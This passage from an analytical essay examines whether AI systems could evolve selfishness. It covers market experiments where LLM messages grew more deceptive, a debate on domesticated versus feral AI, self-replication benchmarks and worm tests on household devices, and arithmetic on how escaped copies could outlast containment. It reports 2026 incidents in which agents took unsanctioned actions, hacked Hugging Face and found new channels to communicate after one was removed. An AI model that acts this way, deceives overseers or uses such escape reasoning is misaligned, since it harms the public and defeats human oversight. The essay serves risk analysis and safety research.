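These changes took very few generations. About two agents were replaced per round under the token charge, so the population turned over roughly two and a half times. Under fines it turned over less than once. In eight of the ten token-charge runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Much of the change was therefore close to one-step selection among prompts the model had written, which should not be expected to produce complex adaptations. But a market can evidently make agents worse at their job long before such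 adaptations have time to evolve.

### Models that adapt to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used competition to train models. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate or two social media posts about a news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the one they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's stated reasons. The models did not reproduce, so the experiment tests how training on an audience's choices changes a model, not how natural selection changes a population.

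The table gives results for the second version, which used two small models, Qwen and Llama. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive.

| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
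| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election task also rose by two to three percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose by less than half a point. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented more products but sold hardly any better, and Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the larger sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024, and GPT-4o's grades varied across three passes. In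 two of them, the trained and untrained models had the same rate of misleading pitches.

The large increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. What a model learns therefore depends a good deal on the audience used to train it. The improvement in persuasion was real, since human judges preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

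In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues let agents rewrite their own instructions after competing for contracts. Without explicit permission to deceive, six models won 2–10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20–48% afterwards. The share of sessions in which they made at least one false claim rose from 84–94% to 90–98%. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. The experiment cannot establish this, because the agents rewrote their instructions only once and did not reproduce.

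The results also leave it unclear whether an honest agent could have won. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when told to favour honesty, but by the paper's definitions it still made more than five false claims per session, more than agents given no such guidance.

### Cooperation across generations

Other researchers have used games in which agents can give up resources to help each other. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each of 12 agents ten units of a resource. The agents met in pairs for 12 rounds, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received double that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last donation and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the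 survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations.

Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, and it rose and then collapsed in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Initial generosity seemed to matter, since Claude's agents started by giving 50–54% of their resources in the successful runs and 44% and 47% in the others. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they displaced, so generosity could help an agent survive. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral version for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of this bias from that of selection.

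These models are now old, and studies of newer ones have produced conflicting results. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a bias towards cooperation persisted among 12 agents. The experiment used the Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and each new copy replaces an existing agent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who imitate more successful peers, with occasional mutations. The study of 12 agents reports that newer models made outcomes worse in the larger simulation, but leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the difference.

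Population size could matter a great deal. In a Moran process with 12 members, a mutant with no advantage has an 8.3% chance of taking over, and one with a 3% advantage has a 9.8% chance, so the outcome is nearly all luck. With 300 members the chances are 0.3% and 2.9%, which makes the mutant with the advantage almost nine times as likely to take over as the one without it. A cooperative habit may therefore survive in a tiny population simply because selection has little effect there.

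Which agents spread also depends on the game they play. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has agents compete by writing programs, and compares agents that aim to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise their payoff. Each type's share of the population grows or shrinks with its payoff. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a short program can reward cooperation and punish defection. Payoff-maximisers won in the Coin Game, which requires reasoning about positions and timing, and deceptive agents did not win either game.

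Some experiments described as "cultural evolution" involve no copying between agents. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose rules and choose one by vote to apply to everyone. Whether good rules emerge depends partly on tendencies the model acquired in training, so cooperation in such a group is weak evidence about what selection favours.

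Cooperation among AI agents can also harm people. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that act for rival firms and collude on prices, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* cites an experiment by Tian in which agents did so. An agent could therefore cooperate with other agents and still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense.

### From a designed environment to a real market

Across these experiments, exploitation spread where it benefited the exploiter and others could not prevent it, while cooperation sometimes spread where agents could recognise and reward it. This is evidence against both a general rule that selection makes AI systems selfish and the assumption that it will keep them helpful. The outcome depends on payoffs that the experimenters chose, so the results apply to a real market only to the extent that its payoffs are similar.

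In the arithmetic market, whether selection favours accuracy can depend on the price of tokens and how often customers detect mistakes. Suppose agents pay for tokens and also pay the fine of 500 whenever a customer detects a mistake. A careful agent uses 443 tokens and gets 94% of answers right, and a hasty one uses 160 tokens and gets 10% right, as in the final rounds of the two markets. At one unit per token, the careful agent does better only if customers detect more than about 67% of mistakes. If tokens cost a tenth as much, detecting 7% is enough. Cheap computing and easy checking therefore favour accuracy, and buyers who can't judge the work may end up with the hasty agent.

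Unlike the simulated customers, real ones can also leave, share their experiences and change what they pay for. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Suppliers can intervene too. OpenAI's system rejected the two researchers' attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material, though they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

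Simulations may become more realistic as AI agents do more of the buying. A sales model trained on simulated customers would then sell to similar customers, and the people who pay might never read the pitch.

Of these experiments, Tierra most resembles the open internet, because nobody chose which programs succeeded. But Ray gave every program memory and processor time, whereas a program on the internet would have to get both from people who might notice and cut it off.

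## Selection by people and selection without them

Ray gave the programs in Tierra no task, and some evolved into parasites. Dog breeders choose which dogs will have puppies, and most dogs are friendly and obedient. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, so we cannot use those conditions to predict whether AI systems will become selfish. Much depends on who controls reproduction and what they reward, and philosophers and biologists disagree about what this implies for AI.

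### Several ways of being Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's scale from paradigm to marginal cases of Darwinian populations. It consists of several scales, so a population can be highly Darwinian in one respect and barely Darwinian in another. These scales cover the fidelity of copying, the effects of small changes, how far success depends on a member's own features rather than its circumstances, and how specialised reproduction is. Reproduction is highly specialised in animals, because only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation.

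The spread of a model preinstalled on a popular phone may depend on the phone maker's contracts and little on the model's own features, such as its weights. But if a company makes every copy of a model from one master file, reproduction is highly specialised. Unless a developer saves it, whatever a running copy picks up in conversation disappears when the copy stops running, just as a change in an animal's muscles disappears when the animal dies.

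Boudry and Friederich think the most important question is whether intelligent agents direct the process. People can design new variants instead of waiting for accidents, and they can choose which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think choosing matters more, because breeders can get what they want even from random variation. Lewontin's conditions include nothing about whether people design or choose the variants. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeding. He distinguished methodical selection, in which the breeder aims at a result, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed merely by favouring some animals over others.

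### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems fit the definition better than cats do, because developers decide which systems to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

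Critics accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He includes selection by people when he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but relies on examples of wild animals when he argues that natural selection produces selfishness.

Selection by people can reverse which trait spreads. Suppose aggressive dogs get more food and would leave 10% more puppies than docile ones, but breeders prevent one in five aggressive dogs from reproducing. The aggressive dogs then leave 12% fewer puppies than docile ones, and their ratio to docile dogs halves every five or six generations, even though they still compete for food just as fiercely.

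Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that whether breeding counts as natural selection depends on how the term is defined. Under either definition, Hendrycks would have to show that what developers and customers reward also favours selfish systems.

Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich's argument is only about selfishness that nobody wanted.

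A harder case is an AI system that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. Natural selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers reacting effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness but a weaker one to the claim that selection spreads it, because training might produce some selfish systems by accident, and testing would remove only those that hid their selfishness badly.

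### Aircraft and reactors

Hendrycks expects companies to sacrifice safety to beat their rivals. Boudry and Friederich give two examples of industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines want passengers to trust them, so they investigate accidents thoroughly and publicise their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

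Safety standards for nuclear power rose over several decades, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources measured by deaths per unit of energy, even with its accidents included. Regulation, liability laws and customers' preferences all contributed to this.

Boudry and Friederich see two reasons why AI might be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general AI system could do harm in ways that nobody has thought of. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. They argue that neither difference would make selection favour selfishness.

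The comparison with aviation refutes the general rule that competition always erodes safety, but it is less convincing as a forecast for AI. Air crashes are conspicuous, they kill the airline's own customers, and the rest of the industry survives to learn from them. Harm from an AI agent may fall on outsiders or go unnoticed, and the worst failures that Hendrycks fears might leave nobody able to correct them. An AI agent might also behave differently when it is being inspected, which an aircraft does not.

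### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. If these systems also varied, many generations of selection could give them drives to survive and dominate, and they might resist being switched off. In the dog example, aggressive dogs would regain their 10% advantage once the breeders were gone, and their ratio to docile dogs would double about every seven generations.

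Escape would not immediately undo the effects of breeding. A commenter on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* by Boudry pointed out that feral dogs are not like wolves, which people never domesticated. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI systems trained to be docile might also stay fairly docile after escaping. But AI systems can lose their docility faster than dogs can, because someone could fine-tune a system to remove it before releasing the system.

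Boudry and Friederich also doubt that escape would necessarily lead to blind selection. Highly intelligent AI systems could plan their own improvements and would have little reason to rely on trial and error. People have already brought livestock and much of their culture under deliberate control, so Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to become less important as intelligence increases.

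Hanson's space colonists suggest a problem with this argument, because they plan intelligently and selection still determines whose preferences prevail. Several self-improving AI systems could compete in the same way. Foresight would end selection among them only if one system dominated the rest or they could enforce an agreement.

### Many breeders or none

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry challenged this reassuring view in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS on 20 April 2026. According to the abstract in The Living Library, evolvable AI means systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The breeder scenario corresponds to domestication and the ecosystem scenario to going feral. Such systems would not need great intelligence to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals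 although it has no intelligence.

Boudry first responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). PNAS later published a condensed version of his objections and a reply by Müller and colleagues dated 2 July 2026. Boudry answered the reply in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that he and Friederich presume central control over copying. With open weights, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He thinks that such diversity makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

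The charge that Boudry and Friederich presume central control has some basis. They had written that decisions to copy and distribute AI systems must follow "some overarching principles of planning" if the systems are to stay domesticated, but thousands of independent hobbyists have no such plan.

Price's equation helps show when diversity among selectors protects people. If half of the selectors give a trait a 3% advantage and an equally influential half give it a 3% disadvantage, the trait's overall covariance with fitness is zero. But a trait that helps a model under every selector, such as being cheap to run or hard to remove, still spreads. Diversity also makes it more likely that at least one line will be dangerous. If each of 500 independent groups had a 1% chance of producing a dangerous line, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did.

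Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that selection continues after an AI system is released. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that people still breed these versions for human purposes, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He objects to calling such versions "selfish", just as he sees no point in saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people by making it fluffy.

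This is mostly a dispute about definitions, since both sides expect some people to produce harmful AI systems. Darwin's concept of unconscious selection covers the cases between deliberate and natural selection. For example, if people set up a platform to automatically promote whatever gets the most clicks, an addictive or deceptive version can win without anyone wanting it to.

People's control over selection depends on whether they can stop a harmful version from being copied. *Evolvable AI* recommends restricting replication and treating model variants as genetic material. *Robot Evolution* similarly proposes letting robots reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit their numbers, test each new robot and shut down production. Replication is easier to restrict in robots, which need factories and parts, than in software, because no one can take back every copy of a model's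 weights once people have downloaded them.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have another objection to the comparison with animals. Breeders selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, such as fur colour and the taste of milk, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

The contrast is overstated, because breeders also selected for tameness. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable. A better objection is that breeders did not select cattle for abilities that would help them escape, such as opening gates.

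Boudry replies that greater ability does not automatically bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay the best humans, but they are no harder to control.

The disagreement can be stated as a question about how capability correlates with controllability. Suppose each round of selection raises the average capability of AI models by one standard deviation. If controllability has a correlation of −0.3 with capability, and models inherit both traits fully, controllability falls by 0.3 standard deviations per round. After ten rounds, the average model would be less controllable than about 99.9% of the original population. If the correlation were zero, controllability would not change. Developers could offset the decline by rejecting the least controllable models, if they could identify them.

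Chess is a poor test because skill at chess does not help a system get around restrictions, while skill at programming can. A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* cited an incident in which a system driven by OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This is evidence that more capable systems can be harder to contain, but not that selection gave them a drive to escape. However, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on alignment tests. Whether more capable systems tend to be harder or easier to control is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of capability.

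Alignment tests mostly measure behaviour, so they can miss the rare catastrophic failures that worry Müller and colleagues. Boudry accepts that developers will probably have to judge complex systems from the outside and that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics.

Farmers had accidents too. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. The two sides agree about the method but differ over how much harm its failures could do. A farmer can destroy a crop of poisonous potatoes, whereas a developer may have supplied the same model to millions of customers before a rare failure appears. However, developers can run far more tests than farmers, and they have made some progress in examining models' internal workings.

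### Whether apparent deception is an adaptation

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that AI models already show "deceptive competence", which makes it harder for people to select the safe ones. Boudry attributes the apparent deception to the human writing the models are trained on. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Deception would be an evolved trait only if deceptive systems passed it on and outcompeted honest ones over many generations. He argues that deception currently reduces a model's fitness, because laboratories respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases.

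In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that the deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether or not it evolved, and that it could help them acquire the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry answers that this is only the appearance of deception. A moth benefits from deceptive wing markings because they help its genes spread, but he thinks a deployed language model gains nothing comparable from misleading anyone.

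Drexler had argued that nanomachines were unlikely to evolve by accident, and he takes a similar view of AI. In an essay that Boudry quotes, he writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He also points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand for brief tasks and coordinate with "no persistent, unified entity". This fits the deep rejection of anthropomorphism that *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes as one of the cornerstones of his outlook.

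Drexler gives a good reason not to assume that AI systems have an animal's instinct for self-preservation. But selection can favour selfish traits, in Hendrycks's sense, without acting on whole systems. An animal's genes mostly contribute to its survival because they depend on the same eggs or sperm to reach the next generation. A component that developers reuse in many AI systems does not depend on any one of them, so it could spread even if it harmed some of them. AI systems may also become less fragmented. A commenter on Boudry's essay expects agents whose goals stay fairly coherent over long periods, because the tasks that agents can handle keep getting longer.

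If a model's false statement persuades someone to hand over a password, the damage is the same whether or not we define the behavior as deception. Whether deception affects which models spread is an empirical question, and Boudry's two essays suggest different answers. If laboratories select against models that they catch deceiving people, deception can hurt a model's prospects, but deception that customers like and nobody detects could improve them. El and Zou's experiments illustrate the danger, since training on an audience's choices made one model's social media posts considerably less truthful.

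### Imperfect containment

If AI systems did escape, attempts to remove them would favour the ones that were hardest to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to the way antibiotics promote resistant bacteria, in another passage that Boudry quotes. They make an exception only for control that is "100% efficient". Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

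Control does not have to be perfect to work, however. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a program escape, each copy makes 20 more, and defenders delete 99% of the new copies before they can reproduce. Each copy then leaves 0.2 surviving copies on average, and the population dies out after making about 25,000 copies. If one copy in a million is a variant that defenders catch only 90% of the time, there is about a 2.5% chance that such a variant ever appears, and defenders would probably delete it too.

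Now suppose that defenders delete only 94% of the ordinary copies. Each copy leaves 1.2 successors, so the population grows. After about 25 generations it has made nearly ten million copies, including nine or ten of the evasive variants, at least one of which has probably survived. The variant then doubles each generation. Containment therefore selects for escape in both cases. But strong containment may end the population before there is an evasive variant to select, even if it misses some copies, just as smallpox disappeared although vaccination never reached everyone.

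Boudry expects escaped systems that survive to face a long arms race like the one between hackers and antivirus companies. He notes that parasites and predators rarely wipe out their hosts or prey. Humans are an exception, having driven several large animal species to extinction, but he argues that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems and not just large, unintelligent animals.

The comparison with parasites works as long as AI systems need people to run data centres and power stations. Systems that no longer needed people would compete with them for resources, and competitors can drive each other to extinction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research bases its warning on this kind of competition, arguing that an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources vital to human survival.

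### Precaution

Müller and colleagues quote the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go further, arguing that when the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in that range.

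Boudry objects that the principle neglects the benefits lost by giving up a technology. During the COVID pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. He mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", but questions whether machine-learning experts are the right people to judge if AI systems will have goals of their own.

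The Rio wording avoids much of this criticism, because a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective. Preparing for the worst outcome is harder to defend as a general rule, since banning a technology that would have saved many lives could also have terrible consequences.

Comparing costs and benefits may be enough to justify some safeguards. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a $10 billion safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than one in ten thousand. Boudry himself supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the dispute about precaution matters more for expensive restrictions than for this ban.

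### How close the ecosystem scenario is

Both sides think blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry finds it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral. They disagree mainly about timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people still choose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. He is right about selection in that system, but its agents write their own modifications, so people have already given up some control over variation.

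*Evolvable AI* asks whether the world is approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where doctors first identified COVID-19. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that they made the comparison because experts knew how new animal diseases could reach humans, and stricter regulation could have limited these routes. Read this way, the comparison supports acting early but is not evidence that the danger is close. For evidence that it is close, they cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, though they do not claim that this ability evolved.

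Without a measurable threshold like the one Rana and Singh call for, people can describe the same system as safely domesticated or nearly feral. One possible measure, suggested by the containment example, is the average number of working copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. While this number is below one, a population of escaped systems will shrink, but a new variant could raise the number.

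### Humans and AI as one unit

The breeder and ecosystem scenarios both treat people and AI systems as separate populations. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) raises a third possibility, that the two could become a single "evolutionary individual", much as separate microbes once merged to form the first complex cells. It lists people's growing dependence on AI among the early signs of this.

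Most accounts of such mergers begin with independent lineages. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes another route, in which a lineage itself produces new components and its offspring come to inherit them as part of a larger whole. AI could fit this description because people made it.

Dependence alone would not make humans and AI a new unit of selection. In Rainey's definition, the parts of such a unit must share a reproductive fate. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* likewise distinguishes new ways of storing and transmitting information from new units of selection. Children do not currently inherit their parents' chatbots, and a single model serves millions of unrelated people, so there are no lasting combinations of human and AI for selection to act on.

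## Whether AI systems can reproduce outside human control

An AI system that copied itself once onto an outside computer would have escaped, but it would not yet be evolving. In the ecosystem scenario, where nobody controls reproduction, AI systems would have to:

1. obtain computing resources, by buying them, stealing them or persuading someone to provide them
2. keep running there without being shut down
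3. make copies that can make further copies
4. pass on their differences to those copies
5. leave more or fewer copies because of those differences

An AI system that found computers to run on and kept copying itself could spread widely without changing, like a nanomachine that has lost its shut-off circuit. Müller and colleagues write that the ecosystem scenario becomes possible once AI systems can replicate "with heritable variation".

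### How well models manage the separate steps

Researchers can test some of these abilities one at a time without releasing anything. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 tasks for this purpose. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

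Models were best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and they struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. This unevenness can make replication less likely than the average success rate suggests. Suppose that replication takes four steps and that success at one doesn't affect the others. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at every step completes about 13% of its attempts. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at two steps and 25% at the other two has the same average, but it completes fewer than 6%.

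Even a 13% success rate could sustain a population, because a program can try again. If each attempt carries a 10% risk that defenders find and delete the program, it makes ten attempts on average and leaves 1.3 copies, so the population grows. At a 20% risk, it leaves about 0.65 copies and the population dies out. RepliBench scores do not include this risk. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

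Some papers report that AI models have copied themselves in test environments. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many such environments to "soft jelly". He adds that a hacker who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very easy to notice.

Accounts also differ on whether models copy themselves unasked. Müller and colleagues cite a paper in which AI systems did so without explicit prompting, but AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Both could be right, since a model might copy itself to achieve an assigned goal that doesn't mention copying.

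### Small models on cheap devices

A smaller model is easier to move and can run on weaker hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests by the AI company Anthropic on whether small models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a far larger model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test.

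That test used eight simulated devices with an entrance deliberately left open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion weights, on each one. A fully successful trial therefore produced eight copies of the small model and no new copies of GLM-5.2. The small model was a replicator in the sense used here, but it did not do the copying, and switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the process. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied self-spreading programs since the early 2000s, calls the result "not full propagation" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

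The models that can do the job are still much too large for the devices. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, while the television boxes had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. One copy would need at least 250 of the 4-gigabyte boxes. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second, or about 1,000 tokens in 43 minutes. Splitting a model across boxes also makes it more likely to fail. If each box has a 1% chance of being unplugged on any given day, a model that needs all 15 has a 14% chance of losing at least one that day.

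Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Even if the forecast is right about ability, it may be of little use for predicting how widely small replicators would spread, because matching GLM-5.2 in this test would only show that a small model could enter unprotected devices.

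### How fast such a population could evolve

Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. Centrum.cz reports an estimate that a network of hijacked devices as large as Kimwolf, an existing criminal network, could hold about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 data-centre processors. Starting from a single copy, the population would fill the network after 17 doublings, or about 12 weeks if each doubling took five days. As with nanomachines, the population would run out of room before selection had many generations to act. Further generations would depend on existing copies being replaced, which might happen if owners cleaned their devices and other copies then reinfected them.

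Selection requires differences between copies, and AI systems with identical weights can still differ in what they have learned. In one of Anthropic's tests, a small model passed notes from one generation to the next. According to Centrum.cz, its success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Bailey told Engadget that an AI network would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour as some conventional worms do, which Anthropic didn't attempt. That requirement seems too strict, because inherited notes and prompts can change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed.

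The improvement in this test may not have been due to selection. If every lineage learned the same lessons, the gain would belong in the transmission term of Price's equation. Selection would begin if lineages kept different notes and those with better notes made more copies. Suppose one lineage's notes let it succeed in 84% of its attempts to copy itself, while the rest of the population succeeded in 61%. With equal numbers of attempts, the better lineage would leave 38% more copies per generation and could grow from a thousandth of the population to half in about 22 generations, or less than four months at five days per generation. A trait with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread from one member to a whole population of 100,000, or more than ten years at the same pace.

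### The incidents of 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

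Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but that figure doesn't measure heritable variation. Two runs of the same model start from the same weights, so any difference between them is lost unless someone saves it. Differences between the models could be heritable, but AISI decided how many times to run each one.

The attack on Hugging Face in July came closer to a form of inheritance, because the agents shared information. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in an internal database during cybersecurity tests, and found another way to communicate after researchers removed that channel. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying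 to understand how the test was scored.

Such messages can spread a method from one agent to another, which is horizontal transmission. The agents themselves would have reproduced only if they had started new agents that could start others in turn. Selection would also have required the new agents to inherit something that affected how many more they started. These findings describe unauthorised action and cooperation, which can be dangerous without reproduction or selection.

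Rule-breaking behaviour could reach later models through training. If a developer trained a model on records of successful runs and failed to notice that some had succeeded by breaking the rules, the new model might learn to break them too. That would be inheritance, but the developer would still control reproduction.

### Computer viruses as a precedent

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves without permission since the 1980s. In a reply to a commenter on one of his essays, Boudry calls them a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". They have not taken over the internet, despite having billions of machines to attack, but defenders haven't eliminated them either. He therefore expects a long arms race with feral AI.

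He also describes these programs as "constantly mutating", although he and Friederich had written that most computer viruses multiply without mutating. The two statements are largely compatible because people write most new versions. Some viruses and worms alter their own appearance or behaviour as they spread, but they use routines that a programmer wrote. The contest with defenders then determines which versions last.

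Mirai shows that a program can do a lot of damage without evolving. In 2016, criminals used it to build a network of hijacked routers and cameras, then attacked Sony's PlayStation Network. The attack also hit a company that helps direct internet traffic, which made Amazon, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many people. Mirai ran on several kinds of device, but Bailey points out that people had to adapt it to each new type of processor.

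An AI system might do that work itself, which is the main reason the precedent might not hold. Bailey considers this the new element in Anthropic's warning, though he does not think the tests demonstrated it convincingly. He expects AI to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than create a wholly new kind of attack. If adapting a program to a new device took an afternoon instead of a month, defenders would face many more versions, even if none inherited anything from the AI's earlier attempts. Defenders can use AI too, so we cannot tell from faster adaptation alone which side would gain.

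The size of AI models helps defenders, since a model that copies itself has to carry gigabytes of weights that a conventional virus doesn't need. But an agent can avoid carrying weights by using someone else's model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a criminal agent that people designed to run on strangers' AI services, much as Tierra's parasites ran their neighbours' code. An agent like this is easier to move, but it stops working if the owners of those services cut it off.

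The long record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even with a 5% chance of a catastrophic worm each year, there would have been a 13% chance of forty years without one. The record also concerns programs that could not plan or solve unfamiliar problems, so it provides less evidence about programs that can.

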